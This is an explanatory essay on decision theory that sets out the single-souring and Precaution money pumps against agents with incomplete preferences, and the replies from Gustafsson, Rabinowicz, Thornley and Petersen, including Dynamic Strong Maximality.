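# Myopic choosers and the single-souring money pump for incomplete preferences

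## The single-souring money pump and how a myopic chooser loses in it

The single-souring money pump is a two-step series of trades from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. The trades can leave an agent with incomplete preferences holding something worse than what it could have kept, even though it never chooses against its own preferences. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor considers the two equally good. Philosophers disagree about whether the risk of such a loss makes incomplete preferences irrational. AI researchers have joined the dispute because of an argument that capable AI will avoid such losses and will therefore maximize expected utility.

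*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an older money pump, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A candidate for a university post prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant post to the full one. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can lead the candidate from the full post to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full one. The candidate now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer, and is ready to pay again. These preferences form a cycle. Incomplete preferences lack some comparisons but need not form a cycle, and the pump that exploits the missing comparisons is less reliable than the dean's.

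### Indifference and preferential gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent that prefers neither might be indifferent between them, as most people are between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Removing a bill from either pot ends that indifference, because the agent then prefers the fuller pot. But the agent might instead be unable to rank the egg against the album. Adding a one-dollar fee to the egg may not change that, even though the agent would certainly rather have the egg without the fee.

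The exact definitions apply to prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. (Getting the egg for certain is a sure prospect, with only one possible outcome.) They all build on one relation, "at least as preferred as", written ≿:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds, but Y ≿ X does not.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: each is at least as preferred as the other.
- Preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither is at least as preferred as the other.

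Completeness is the axiom that, of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. Indifference satisfies it, but a preferential gap violates it.

Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg with the one-dollar fee. A− is a souring of A, meaning it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A sweetening, A+, is certainly better in one such respect, such as the egg plus a dollar. If the agent's preferences are transitive (roughly, they carry over along a chain), then A ∼ B implies B ≻ A−. But if A ∥ B, the agent can have A ≻ A− and still have B ∥ A−.

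Gustafsson makes this tolerance of small losses part of the definition of a gap. His reason is that relabelling every indifference in a well-behaved set of preferences as a gap, and changing nothing else, would not make the agent easier to exploit, so the label alone cannot matter. He then adds the substantive assumption that the tolerance is symmetrical, so that if a gap between A and B persists when one option is made slightly worse, it also persists when the other is made slightly worse instead. The definition and the assumption together guarantee that, for any gap between A and B, some souring A− satisfies A ≻ A− ∥ B. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) works out the rationality conditions under which a small change reveals incompleteness in a real agent's preferences. If a dollar's difference does not sway the agent, that shows a gap only if those conditions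 hold.

An agent maximizes expected utility if each final outcome can be assigned a number so that the agent ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' numbers. Of any two averages, one is at least as large as the other, so such an agent ranks every pair of prospects and therefore satisfies Completeness.

Orthodox decision theory assumes Completeness, but the axiom has always been open to doubt. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Some theories of choice under ambiguous evidence don't assume it. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, mention Isaac Levi's and Truman Bewley's theories, which allow an agent with little idea of the chances to have no ranking of two gambles.

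### The two trades

Gustafsson named the "Single-Souring Money Pump" in 2022 and credits the case to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997. The agent starts with A and has the preferences A ≻ A−, A ∥ B and B ∥ A−.

```
node 1 --- keep A ----------> A
   |
   +--- trade A for B ---> node 2 --- keep B -----------> B
                              |
                              +--- trade B for A− ------> A−
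```

At node 1, the agent can keep the egg and stop, or swap it for the album and go on to node 2. There it can keep the album or pay one dollar to swap it for the egg. The agent sees this whole tree before it starts. Gustafsson requires this for any money-pump argument, since an agent who loses to someone with more knowledge need not be irrational.

Of the three ways through the tree, making both trades is a dominated strategy, because it ends in something strictly less preferred than what another available series of choices would have given. The agent pays a dollar to end up with the egg it started with. The only strict preference that counts against making both trades is the preference for A over A−, and no node offers a direct choice between those two.

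### The myopic chooser

A myopic chooser judges each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. At node 1, it chooses between the egg and the album. It has a gap between them, so neither swapping nor refusing goes against its preferences. If it swaps, it then chooses at node 2 between the album and A−, the egg with a fee. It has a gap here too, so it may swap or refuse. If it swaps again, it ends with A− without ever choosing an option it liked less than the alternative at that node.

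In a model that Gustafsson takes up from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, an agent with a gap is undecided between two complete rankings. One ranking puts the album first, then the egg, then the egg with the fee (B ≻ A ≻ A−). The other puts the album last (A ≻ A− ≻ B). The trade at node 1 is an improvement according to the first ranking, and the trade at node 2 is an improvement according to the second. Making both trades is a loss according to either ranking, because both place A above A−. The myopic chooser loses by relying on a different ranking for each trade.

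An agent with complete and transitive preferences cannot lose in this tree, however short-sighted it is. If it prefers the egg to the album, it stops at node 1. If it prefers the album or is indifferent between the two, it prefers the album to the egg with a fee, so it stops at node 2. The preferential gap therefore helps cause the loss.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it faces a gap. With probability 1/2 it keeps A. With probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 it makes only the trade at node 1 and ends with B. With the remaining probability of 1/4 it makes both trades and loses, ending with A−. One such tree does modest harm, but an agent that met ten of them, each with its own pair of goods, would lose in at least one with probability about 94 per cent (1 − (3/4)^10).

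Gustafsson calls a series of offers like the egg-and-album trades a non-forcing money pump, because the agent may take every losing step without being irrational but is not rationally required to take them all. The dean's scheme is different, at least against a myopic candidate, who would have to act against a preference to refuse any of the three changes of contract. An exploiter who offers the egg-and-album trades may end up with an egg in place of an album, which, as Gustafsson points out, need not be in the exploiter's interest or against the agent's.

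The loss is partly due to the chooser's myopia, not just the gap in its preferences. A myopic chooser knows every offer that is coming but considers only the present one, which is a defect whatever its preferences are. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* calls myopic agents "unnatural" for much this reason. Gustafsson does not rest his case on them either. He criticizes Martin Peterson for tacitly assuming a myopic agent in a 2007 argument, which concluded that making the trade at node 1 must be rationally permitted. Gustafsson thinks foresight blocks this pump, and he builds another one for agents who have foresight.

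### The naive chooser

A chooser can look at the whole tree and still lose. A naive chooser considers all the available plans, decides which outcomes would be acceptable if it were choosing among all of them, and starts on a plan that leads to an acceptable one. It does not consider whether it will later depart from that plan.

By a common standard, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, a prospect is acceptable if and only if no feasible prospect is strictly preferred to it. At node 1 the feasible prospects are A, B and A−. The rule excludes A−, since A is strictly preferred to it, and allows A and B. The naive chooser can therefore start with the plan to swap the egg for the album and keep the album.

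At node 2 the agent reconsiders its plans. A, the egg without a fee, is no longer available, so only B and A− are feasible, and neither is strictly preferred to the other. The rule that excluded A− when A was available now allows it, although the agent's preferences among the three goods have not changed. If the agent takes A−, it ends up exactly where the myopic chooser did. If it chooses by a fair coin at each stage, the probabilities are also the same: 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for A−.

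The agent would have avoided this loss if it had carried out its plan. It would also have avoided it by never accepting an offer less preferred than an option it had previously turned down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces this rule to Thornley, with a formal version by Sami Petersen.

Gustafsson has since published another pump for myopic agents, "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated", but it targets cyclic preferences, as its illustration indicates. The illustration, which Futility Closet's *Express* (2025) reproduced, shows an impossible stairway with A above B, B above C and C above A.

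### What the agent does at a gap

Myopic choice determines which options an agent compares, but not what the agent does when it cannot rank them. It could flip a coin, or it could follow a rule suggested by the AI researcher John Wentworth and trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it already has. An agent that follows Wentworth's rule is fully myopic, since it considers only what it has and what it is offered. It is still safe in the single-souring pump, because it does not strictly prefer the album to the egg and so keeps the egg at node 1 and never reaches node 2.

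Wentworth thinks of such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with a complete ranking and a veto. The rule amounts to refusing any trade that at least one member ranks as a step down, and one of Rabinowicz's two members would veto trading A for B.

Wentworth's rule leads to a loss when the second offer is a sweetening. In the single-sweetening pump, the agent again starts with A and can trade it for B at node 1, but at node 2 it can trade B for A+, the egg plus a dollar. Its preferences are A+ ≻ A, A ∥ B and B ∥ A+. An agent that follows the rule refuses the album at node 1, as before, and keeps the plain egg. It is now certain to follow the dominated strategy, because making both trades would have brought it the egg and a dollar.

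*Why Not Subagents?* illustrates the problem with pizza. An agent consists of two subagents, John and David, and has a mushroom pizza. John vetoes a trade from mushroom to anchovy. David vetoes a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and they are stuck with mushroom. (Pepperoni is not literally a sweetening of mushroom, but it has the same place in the structure as A+.)

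A naive chooser does well here. At node 1 the Maximization Rule excludes A, because A+ is feasible and strictly preferred to it. The agent can reach the two acceptable results, B and A+, only by trading at node 1, so it trades. Neither option at node 2 is worse than something it passed up. The table gives the probability that each kind of agent ends with a dominated result.

| How the agent chooses | Single-souring pump | Single-sweetening pump |
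|---|---|---|
| Myopic, fair coin at each gap | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Myopic, trades only for what it strictly prefers | 0 | 1 |
| Myopic, always trades at a gap | 1 | 0 |
| Naive, fair coin among acceptable plans | 1/4 | 0 |

If a myopic agent trades with the same probability t at every preferential gap, it loses with probability t² in the single-souring pump and 1 − t in the single-sweetening pump. No value of t makes both probabilities zero. Lowering t makes the agent less likely to end up with a worse version of what it had, but more likely to miss improvements that are two steps away.

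The loss in the single-souring pump is better evidence against incomplete preferences than the loss in the single-sweetening pump, though. In the single-sweetening pump, a myopic agent with the complete preferences A+ ≻ A ≻ B would still refuse to trade the egg for an album it likes less, and so would still miss the extra dollar. That loss comes from not looking ahead and doesn't require a preferential gap. In the single-souring pump, a myopic agent with complete and transitive preferences always comes through unharmed, while one with a gap may not.

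## Gustafsson's case that incomplete preferences are irrational even with foresight

Gustafsson requires that the agent know all the offers in advance. An agent with this knowledge can look ahead, so he finds it implausible that the agent would judge each offer by itself. His own argument is about agents that use backward induction, which means that they predict what they would choose at later nodes and use those predictions when choosing at earlier ones.

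Backward induction would protect even the dean's candidate, whose preferences are cyclic: full post ≻ associate post ≻ assistant post ≻ full post. Suppose the dean offers the assistant post for the full post, then the associate post for the assistant post, and finally the full post minus $20 for the associate post. The candidate can foresee paying at the final offer, so accepting the associate post would mean ending with the full post minus $20, which the candidate likes less than the assistant post. The candidate therefore takes the assistant post, stops there and, as Gustafsson points out, pays nothing.

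The dean can still get the candidate's money by asking for it first. He opens by offering the full post minus $20. If the candidate declines, he offers the associate post, and if the candidate declines that too, the assistant post. A candidate who declines all three offers keeps the full post for free. But the candidate would accept the assistant post at the last offer, and would therefore accept the associate post at the second. The opening choice is then between the full post minus $20 and the associate post, so the candidate pays the $20 to keep the full post.

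Gustafsson also puts the payment first in his pump against incomplete preferences. To build it, he must first work out how an agent with foresight should deal with a preferential gap, which he does with the single-souring pump. In that pump, the agent can swap the egg (A) for the album (B) at node 1, and the album for the egg with a fee (A−) at node 2. Peterson's argument for permitting the first swap works if the agent compares only the egg and the album, but an agent with foresight also considers that the swap may lead to A−.

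Peterson holds that when there is a gap between two options, both are permissible. Gustafsson thinks neither is permissible and neither is irrational, though he adds that the difference does not matter for the money pump. Either way, backward induction does not predict the choice at node 2, because neither taking the album nor taking A− is irrational there.

### Which trade is the mistake

An agent that makes both trades pays a dollar for an egg it could have kept. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent never knowingly does this. He argues that if nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs and preferences, at least one of the two trades must be irrational.

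Someone could argue that the trade at node 2 is the irrational step by appealing to forward induction, which means deliberating on the assumption that one's past choices were rational. It makes no sense to swap the egg for the album in order to get the egg back with a fee. So if the swap was rational, the agent must have made it to get the album, and should keep it.

Gustafsson objects that the agent at node 2 has no reason to care whether its earlier choice was rational. The egg without a fee is no longer available, and having turned it down is a sunk cost. Game theorists use forward induction on other players' moves because a player's past moves can help to predict later ones. An agent could in principle predict its own later choices in the same way, but the choice at node 2 is its last, so it has no later choices to predict.

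He finds further support in what the agent would regret. At node 1 it gave up the egg without a fee, which it preferred to A−, but at node 2 it gave up the album, which it did not prefer to A−. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden suggested in 1987 that agents can escape money pumps by refusing to pay for anything they would regret having turned down for free. Gustafsson replies that this regret is about the choice at node 1, so it gives the agent no reason to refuse at node 2.

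Gustafsson used to be more lenient. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), he argued that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. He held that the swap at node 1 is irrational if the agent goes on to take A−, but permitted if the agent keeps the album. He has since rejected this view of the swap because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what happens after it. He now argues for Completeness first and uses it as a premise in his arguments for transitivity and for Independence, another axiom of expected utility theory, so those arguments depend on his case for Completeness.

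### From four premises to a rule of caution

The argument against swapping at node 1 has four premises:

- Decision-Tree Separability: whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from the present choice.
- The Irrationality of Single Sourings: an agent that knows the whole tree violates a requirement of rationality if it passes up X, moves on to a choice between Y and a souring of X, and takes the souring.
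- Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice, belief or preference is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. (It may depend on what the agent expects to choose.)
- Rational Decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.

Gustafsson derives from them a rule he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can either take X now or move on to a choice between Y and X−, a souring of X. If the agent prefers X to X−, does not prefer Y to X−, and knows what options it will face, the rule requires it to take X now.

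The derivation is a proof by contradiction. Suppose an agent swaps the egg for the album at node 1 and violates no requirement of rationality. If it then took A− at node 2, whether or not it actually would, its beliefs and preferences up to that point would be the same, and by Future-Choice Independence they would be no less rational. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, the two trades together would be irrational. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of them would then be irrational on its own. By Decision-Tree Separability, the trade at node 2 would not be irrational, since the agent has no preference between the options still open to it there. So the trade at node 1 would be irrational. But by Future-Choice Independence, whether the trade at node 1 is irrational cannot depend on what the agent does at node 2. That trade is therefore irrational even if the agent keeps the album,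 which contradicts the supposition.

An agent that follows the rule keeps the egg at node 1, so the single-souring pump fails. The agent gives up the chance of getting the album, but it did not prefer the album to the egg.

Gustafsson also defends a broader rule, precautionary backward induction, with an argument he considers slightly less conclusive. Under this rule, the agent considers everything an option could lead to if the agent made no irrational choices afterwards. The agent must reject the option if some of those results are worse than something the alternative could lead to, and none are better than anything the alternative could lead to. In the single-souring pump, swapping could lead to A−, which is worse than A, but not to anything better than A, so the agent must not swap.

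The broader rule also works in the single-sweetening pump, where the later offer is the egg plus a dollar (A+). Keeping the plain egg is worse than one possible result of swapping and better than none, so the rule requires the agent to swap. The agent then ends with the album or A+, neither of which is dominated. An agent with foresight can therefore avoid a dominated result in both trees.

Wlodek Rabinowicz objected to Rational Decomposition in 2012. In his model of an agent undecided between two rankings, each trade in the single-souring pump is an improvement by one of the rankings, so he held that neither trade is irrational on its own, although making both is. Gustafsson replies that this relies on myopic choice. Rabinowicz then suggested, in correspondence, that the agent might look ahead and be wrongly confident that it would keep the album at node 2.

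Gustafsson replies to the amended case that agents act at particular moments. If an agent violates no requirement at any moment, the irrationality of the whole series never gives it a reason to stop. If the series does make the final step irrational, then one of the choices is irrational, as Rational Decomposition implies.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Caution does not help in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson credits to the economist Peter Hammond. One initial option leads to a choice between B and A−, and the other leads to a choice between A and B− (the album with a one-dollar fee). Whichever option the agent takes, it may pay for something it could have had for free by taking the other, so the rule of caution favors neither. But the agent may also end up with the egg or the album without a fee, so an exploiter could not count on a profit.

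Gustafsson therefore builds the Precaution Money Pump, which forces the agent to pay. The agent starts with the egg and sees the following tree in advance, where A−− is the egg with a two-dollar fee.

```
node 1 --- take A− ---> A−
   |
   +--- decline ---> node 2 --- take A−− ---> A−−
                        |
                        +--- decline ---> node 3 --- take B ---> B

|

+--- decline ---> node 4 --- keep A ----> A

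|

+--- take B− ---> B−
```

The agent has a gap between egg and album that neither a dollar off the album nor two dollars off the egg would close. Gustafsson needs his symmetry assumption here, because the tree contains sourings of both goods. The agent reasons backwards:

1. At node 4 it has a gap between the free egg and the album with a fee, so it might choose either.
2. At node 3 it can have the album for free. If it declines, it might pay a dollar for the same album at node 4, and it does not prefer the egg to the album with a fee. Caution requires it to take the free album.
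3. At node 2 it can have the egg for two dollars. If it declines, it will take the free album at node 3. It has a gap between these, so it might do either.
4. At node 1 it can have the egg for one dollar. If it declines, it might pay two dollars for the same egg at node 2, and it does not prefer the album to the egg at that price. Caution requires it to pay the dollar.

The agent pays a dollar for an egg that it would have kept for free by declining every offer. At node 1, it does not consider keeping the egg for free, because it expects that caution will lead it to take the album at node 3 and so never reach node 4. Caution also leads it to pay one dollar at node 1 to avoid the risk of paying two.

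If the gap persists with larger fees, an exploiter can repeat the scheme and charge much more. Gustafsson describes a version in which the exploiter first demands a large sum to go away. An agent that refuses faces a long series of Precaution Money Pumps with gradually smaller payments.

A known weakness of the backward reasoning is that the agent predicts at node 1 what it would do at nodes 3 and 4, but may be able to reach those nodes only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find it implausible that an agent must keep trusting its own rationality after choosing irrationally. They note that this problem does not arise in trees where every choice that backward induction prescribes ends the series. The Precaution Money Pump is not such a tree, since the agent may decline at node 2 and go on to node 3.

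Gustafsson gets the same result from the weaker assumption that the agent is rational, and trusts itself to be, only at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice. If the agent could reach node 4 in this way, caution would make it irrational to decline at node 3. But it can reach node 4 only by declining at node 3, so it cannot reach node 4 rationally. If node 3 were the last node it could reach rationally, it would take the album there and might do either thing at node 2, so caution would make it irrational to decline at node 1. But it has to decline at node 1 to reach node 3. If node 2 were the last, declining there would be irrational, so it would pay two dollars. At node 1 it would then prefer to pay one dollar, so it cannot rationally reach node 2 either. The agent must therefore pay one dollar at node 1.

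Gustafsson blames the preferences for this and not the payment, which is the rational choice for an agent that has them. When discussing cyclic preferences, he considers the objection that the agent could not have secured the better result, since it cannot make its later choices in advance. He answers that the structure of the agent's preferences prevents it from getting the better result. This answer is less convincing for gaps, because an agent with a gap could decline all four offers here without ever choosing something it liked less than the alternative, while a cyclic agent that declined every offer would act against a preference.

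Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that anyone who infers irrationality from money pumps should also show that suitable preferences are safe from them, and should answer the many existing objections to the inference. They cite the 2022 book and a newer paper by Gustafsson, "A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness" (*Theory and Decision*, 2025), for the claim that incomplete preferences make an agent vulnerable to money pumps. Agents with complete preferences are immune to the set-ups in both works.

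Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one were to compare them. On this view, an agent who hasn't already ranked every pair of prospects could still satisfy Completeness by having a procedure for ranking any pair, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

### An agent that is sure of its later choices

An agent that knows it will choose well seems not to need caution. Suppose the agent follows a tie-breaking rule whenever it has a preferential gap, and is certain at node 1 of the single-souring pump that the rule will make it keep the album at node 2. Swapping then seems to carry no risk. In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent certain it would decline every offer would be choosing at node 1 between paying a dollar for its egg and paying nothing.

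Gustafsson answers that his derivation does not assume anything about what the agent expects to do. He thinks its premises are just as plausible whether or not the agent is certain of what it will do. He suspects that the objection seems appealing because an agent certain of following its tie-breaking rule might seem irrational if it violated that rule at node 2. He concedes that this idea would block his argument, but it contradicts Decision-Tree Separability.

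The answer is valid, but it commits Gustafsson to a harsh verdict. In Rabinowicz's amended case, an agent with excellent grounds for expecting to keep the album swaps at node 1 and then takes A− after all. Gustafsson has to say that the agent was irrational to swap, and would have been even if it had kept the album as expected. It seems at least as natural to say that the agent made a reasonable prediction that turned out to be false. Anyone who finds that description better has a reason to doubt Rational Decomposition or the Irrationality of Single Sourings, which applies to any agent that knows the tree, however well it can predict its own choices.

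The argument still depends most on Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson points out that anyone who accepts the rule of caution outright can do without the other three premises, since he uses them only to derive it. But the pump would still require Decision-Tree Separability at node 4, where the agent may pay a dollar for the album just after turning it down for free. This is acceptable only if the free album no longer counts. If it did count, the agent would refuse to pay and would keep the egg. The agent would then have no reason to take the album at node 3 as a precaution, and the argument for paying at node 1 would fail. Gustafsson assumes Decision-Tree Separability until late in the book, where he defends it against advocates of resolute choice, who think an agent can rationally keep to a plan because it has adopted it.

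## Resolute choice and Dynamic Strong Maximality: avoiding the loss with preferences unchanged

An agent that turns down a free album and then refuses to pay a dollar for it is letting a past offer affect its present choice. Elliott Thornley thinks an agent can do this as a general policy and so keep its preferential gaps without incurring a loss because of them. The policy, which he states in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), is that an agent that previously turned down some option X will not choose anything strictly less preferred than X.

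At node 1 of the single-souring pump, the agent has not turned anything down, so it may keep the egg (A) or swap it for the album (B). If it swaps, it has turned down the egg, so at node 2 the policy rules out taking the egg back for a one-dollar fee (A−), and the agent keeps the album. This is consistent with its preferences, because it never preferred A− to the album.

### The policy in the Precaution Money Pump

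In the Precaution Money Pump, the exploiter offers the egg for one dollar (A−), then the egg for two dollars (A−−), then the free album, and finally a choice between keeping the egg for free and taking the album for one dollar (B−). Thornley's policy changes what the agent can expect of itself at the later nodes:

- At node 4, the agent has turned down the free album, so it cannot pay a dollar for the album. It keeps the egg.
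- At node 3, it has turned down the egg at one dollar and at two. Neither the album nor the free egg is less preferred than those, so it may take the album or decline and keep the egg.
- At node 2, it has turned down the egg at one dollar, so it cannot pay two. It declines.
- At node 1, it has turned down nothing, so the policy does not exclude paying a dollar. But declining can no longer lead to A−− or B−, only to the free egg or the free album.

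Gustafsson's own rule of precautionary backward induction now requires the agent to decline at node 1. Declining could lead to A, which is better than paying the dollar, and could not lead to anything worse than paying. The agent ends with A or B.

But this depends on the agent treating both results as possible. If it knows that it always takes the album in such cases, then at node 1 it compares A− with the album and has a gap between them. It may then pay the dollar, even though it could have kept the egg for free by declining every offer. Thornley claims that his policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for Completeness. The policy does stop this pump from forcing the agent to pay, but it rules out paying only if the agent also compares A− with what it could get by declining every offer, even if it doesn't expect to decline them.

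### Why the policy never goes against a preference

Thornley proves that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it uses backward induction, then it can always follow the policy without choosing something it likes less than the alternative.

Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. An agent with foresight won't move on if it strictly prefers X to both Y and Z. Now suppose that the policy makes it choose Z at the second node, although Y ≻ Z. The policy must then have excluded Y because X ≻ Y. By transitivity, X ≻ Z. The agent therefore prefers X to both Y and Z, so it would not have moved on. Thornley says the proof extends easily to trees with more outcomes.

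The proof fails without transitivity. Suppose the dean lets his candidate, whose preferences are cyclic, either keep the full post or give it up for a choice between the other two. The candidate prefers the assistant post to the full one, so may give up the full post to get it. The policy then excludes the associate post, because the candidate prefers the full post to it. The candidate therefore has to take the assistant post despite preferring the associate one.

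Knowledge of the offers matters because an unexpected choice can leave the agent with no option that the policy allows. An agent might give up the egg, expecting the album, and find that it can only buy the egg back for one dollar or for two, both of which the policy excludes. An agent that knows the tree but does not look ahead can end up in the same position. Thornley argues that the loss in such cases may be due to the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning and need not show a defect in its preferences.

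But the agent needs neither knowledge nor foresight if it can always keep what it has, as in the egg-and-album trades. Suppose it holds Y and has turned down nothing that it prefers to Y. The policy makes it refuse an offer of Z only if it has turned down some X that it prefers to Z. If it also preferred Z to Y, then by transitivity it would prefer X to Y, which contradicts the assumption. So the policy never makes it refuse something it prefers to what it has. This requires only transitive strict preferences and a memory of past offers.

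Foresight is still useful in the single-sweetening pump, where a short-sighted agent can miss the extra dollar without violating the policy.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea into a rule for choosing among whole plans. The rule builds on one from the philosopher Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rational preferences need be neither complete nor transitive.

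Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, first eliminates every option to which the agent strictly prefers another, and then any remaining option that the agent considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose an agent prefers the egg to A−, is indifferent between A− and a vase, and has a gap between the vase and the egg. The ordinary Maximization Rule allows the vase, because the agent prefers nothing to it. Strong Maximality eliminates A− and then the vase. The rules differ here because the agent's preferences are intransitive. If preferences are transitive, the two rules allow the same choices.

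Bradley replaces transitivity with Suzumura consistency, which requires that no chain of "at least as preferred as" lead back to its starting point with a strict preference somewhere along the way. The dean's candidate violates this condition, but the agent with the egg and the vase satisfies it. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option to choose if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent.

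Petersen adds a condition about the past. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), an agent may choose a plan at a given node if and only if:

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available at that node, and
- (b) at no earlier node did the agent have a plan available that it strictly preferred to this one.

At node 1 of the single-souring pump, condition (a) excludes A− and allows A and B. At node 2, A is no longer available and condition (a) allows both B and A−, which is how the naive chooser can lose. Condition (b) excludes A− because the agent could have had A. Condition (b) only narrows the choice among plans that condition (a) already allows, so the agent never has to choose against a preference.

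DSM also covers the agent that expects to take the album at node 3 of the Precaution Money Pump. At node 1, that agent could decline every offer and keep the free egg, which it prefers to A−, so condition (a) excludes paying the dollar, whatever the agent expects to do later. In the single-sweetening pump, the same condition excludes keeping the plain egg.

### What Petersen's theorems prove

Petersen distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. Opportunism is the stronger property.

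The conditions for unexploitability are weak. Petersen proves that a myopic agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences is unexploitable if it uses Strong Maximality and no chance events are involved. Such an agent can still lose in the single-souring pump, but it is not forced to. In the Precaution Money Pump, a myopic agent would refuse to pay a dollar for an egg it already has. Gustafsson can still hold that this pump forces an agent to pay, because he counts caution about one's own later choices as a requirement of rationality.

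The agent needs DSM for opportunism. Petersen first considers naive choosers. Without chance events, a naive chooser that uses DSM can reach all the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, and no others. Any plan it accepts now will remain acceptable as it proceeds, and any plan it accepts later would have been acceptable at the start.

The result also holds with chance events, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Most ordinary risks meet this condition, but a version of Newcomb's problem devised by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus does not, because its predictor responds to what the agent is going to do.

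Petersen covers such cases with a form of backward induction that Rabinowicz proposed in 1995. When the agent foresees a later choice between options it cannot rank, it splits the problem into parts, one for each way that choice could go, solves each part, and picks the best solution. Strong Maximality does not guarantee opportunism under this procedure, because backward induction compares options only locally, but DSM does, even when probabilities depend on the agent's plans.

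When an agent cannot predict its later choice, Gustafsson's rule has it guard against the worse result, whereas Rabinowicz's procedure lets it aim for the better one. The procedure assumes that the agent can count on itself to follow its plan unless it has a positive reason to deviate. Anyone who doubts this will also doubt that the procedure is available in the Precaution Money Pump.

The theorems apply to finite trees and to agents with precise probabilities. They also assume that the agent knows the tree, or at least can assign probabilities to the ways it might unfold. An agent that keeps the egg, unaware that the album would have led to the egg plus a dollar, misses the dollar even if it uses DSM. Petersen points out that this can also happen to an agent with complete preferences, if it is indifferent between the egg and the album. (Whether an agent that uses DSM ends up behaving as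 if its preferences were complete is a separate question.)

### Holding to a plan and remembering what was available

A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out, even where it would not otherwise choose that way. DSM is less restrictive. A resolute agent that enters the Precaution Money Pump planning to keep the egg must decline the album at node 3. An agent using DSM may take the album there, because it could not have had anything it prefers to the album. This agent has to remember which options were available, but not which of them it planned to choose.

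Resolute choice is also an answer to money pumps for cyclic preferences, but there it requires the agent to choose against its preferences. When the dean opens by asking the candidate for $20, the candidate can resolve to decline every offer and keep the full post for free. But it must then turn down the assistant post at the last offer, although it prefers that post to the one it has. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice. Someone might reply that carrying out the plan is still better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this comparison is no longer relevant at the last offer, because the candidate can then abandon the plan for something it prefers.

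A resolute agent might instead revise its preferences to fit its plan. The candidate could come to prefer the full post to the assistant post, or an agent with a gap could come to prefer the album to A−. Gustafsson thinks this supports his side ("the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments"), because if an agent has to change its preferences to escape exploitation, the original ones still seem irrational.

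Neither objection applies to what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, which he credits to Rabinowicz. Under this approach, an agent follows its adopted plan unless it prefers to deviate. This saves an agent with a gap between the egg and the album, but not the dean's candidate, who prefers to deviate at the last offer. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality requires the Conservative Approach, it blocks his derivation of the rule of caution and therefore the Precaution Money Pump.

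### Whether the forgone egg can matter at node 2

Gustafsson denies that rationality requires the Conservative Approach. Suppose the agent plans to keep the egg in the Precaution Money Pump and reaches node 4, where it can still take the album for a dollar (B−). It never preferred keeping the egg to B−. It presumably ruled out B− only because it could have had the same album for free, which it no longer can. The free album is now a sunk cost, like the free egg at node 2 of the single-souring pump, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking B−. If the agent made a mistake, it was turning down the free album at node 3.

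The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that options an agent can no longer reach may still matter. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Benjamin can no longer win, yet the fact that he could have won seems to explain her preference. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly.

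An agent could try to use this reply to defend itself, by saying that paying for the egg after turning it down when it was free is a different outcome from just paying for it. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about that difference for its own sake. The comparison with the mother supports him up to a point, since people value fairness apart from any money pump. But Thornley's policy doesn't require the agent to care about the difference. The agent can have exactly the same preferences at node 2 as before and use its memory of the egg only to settle a choice that those preferences leave open.

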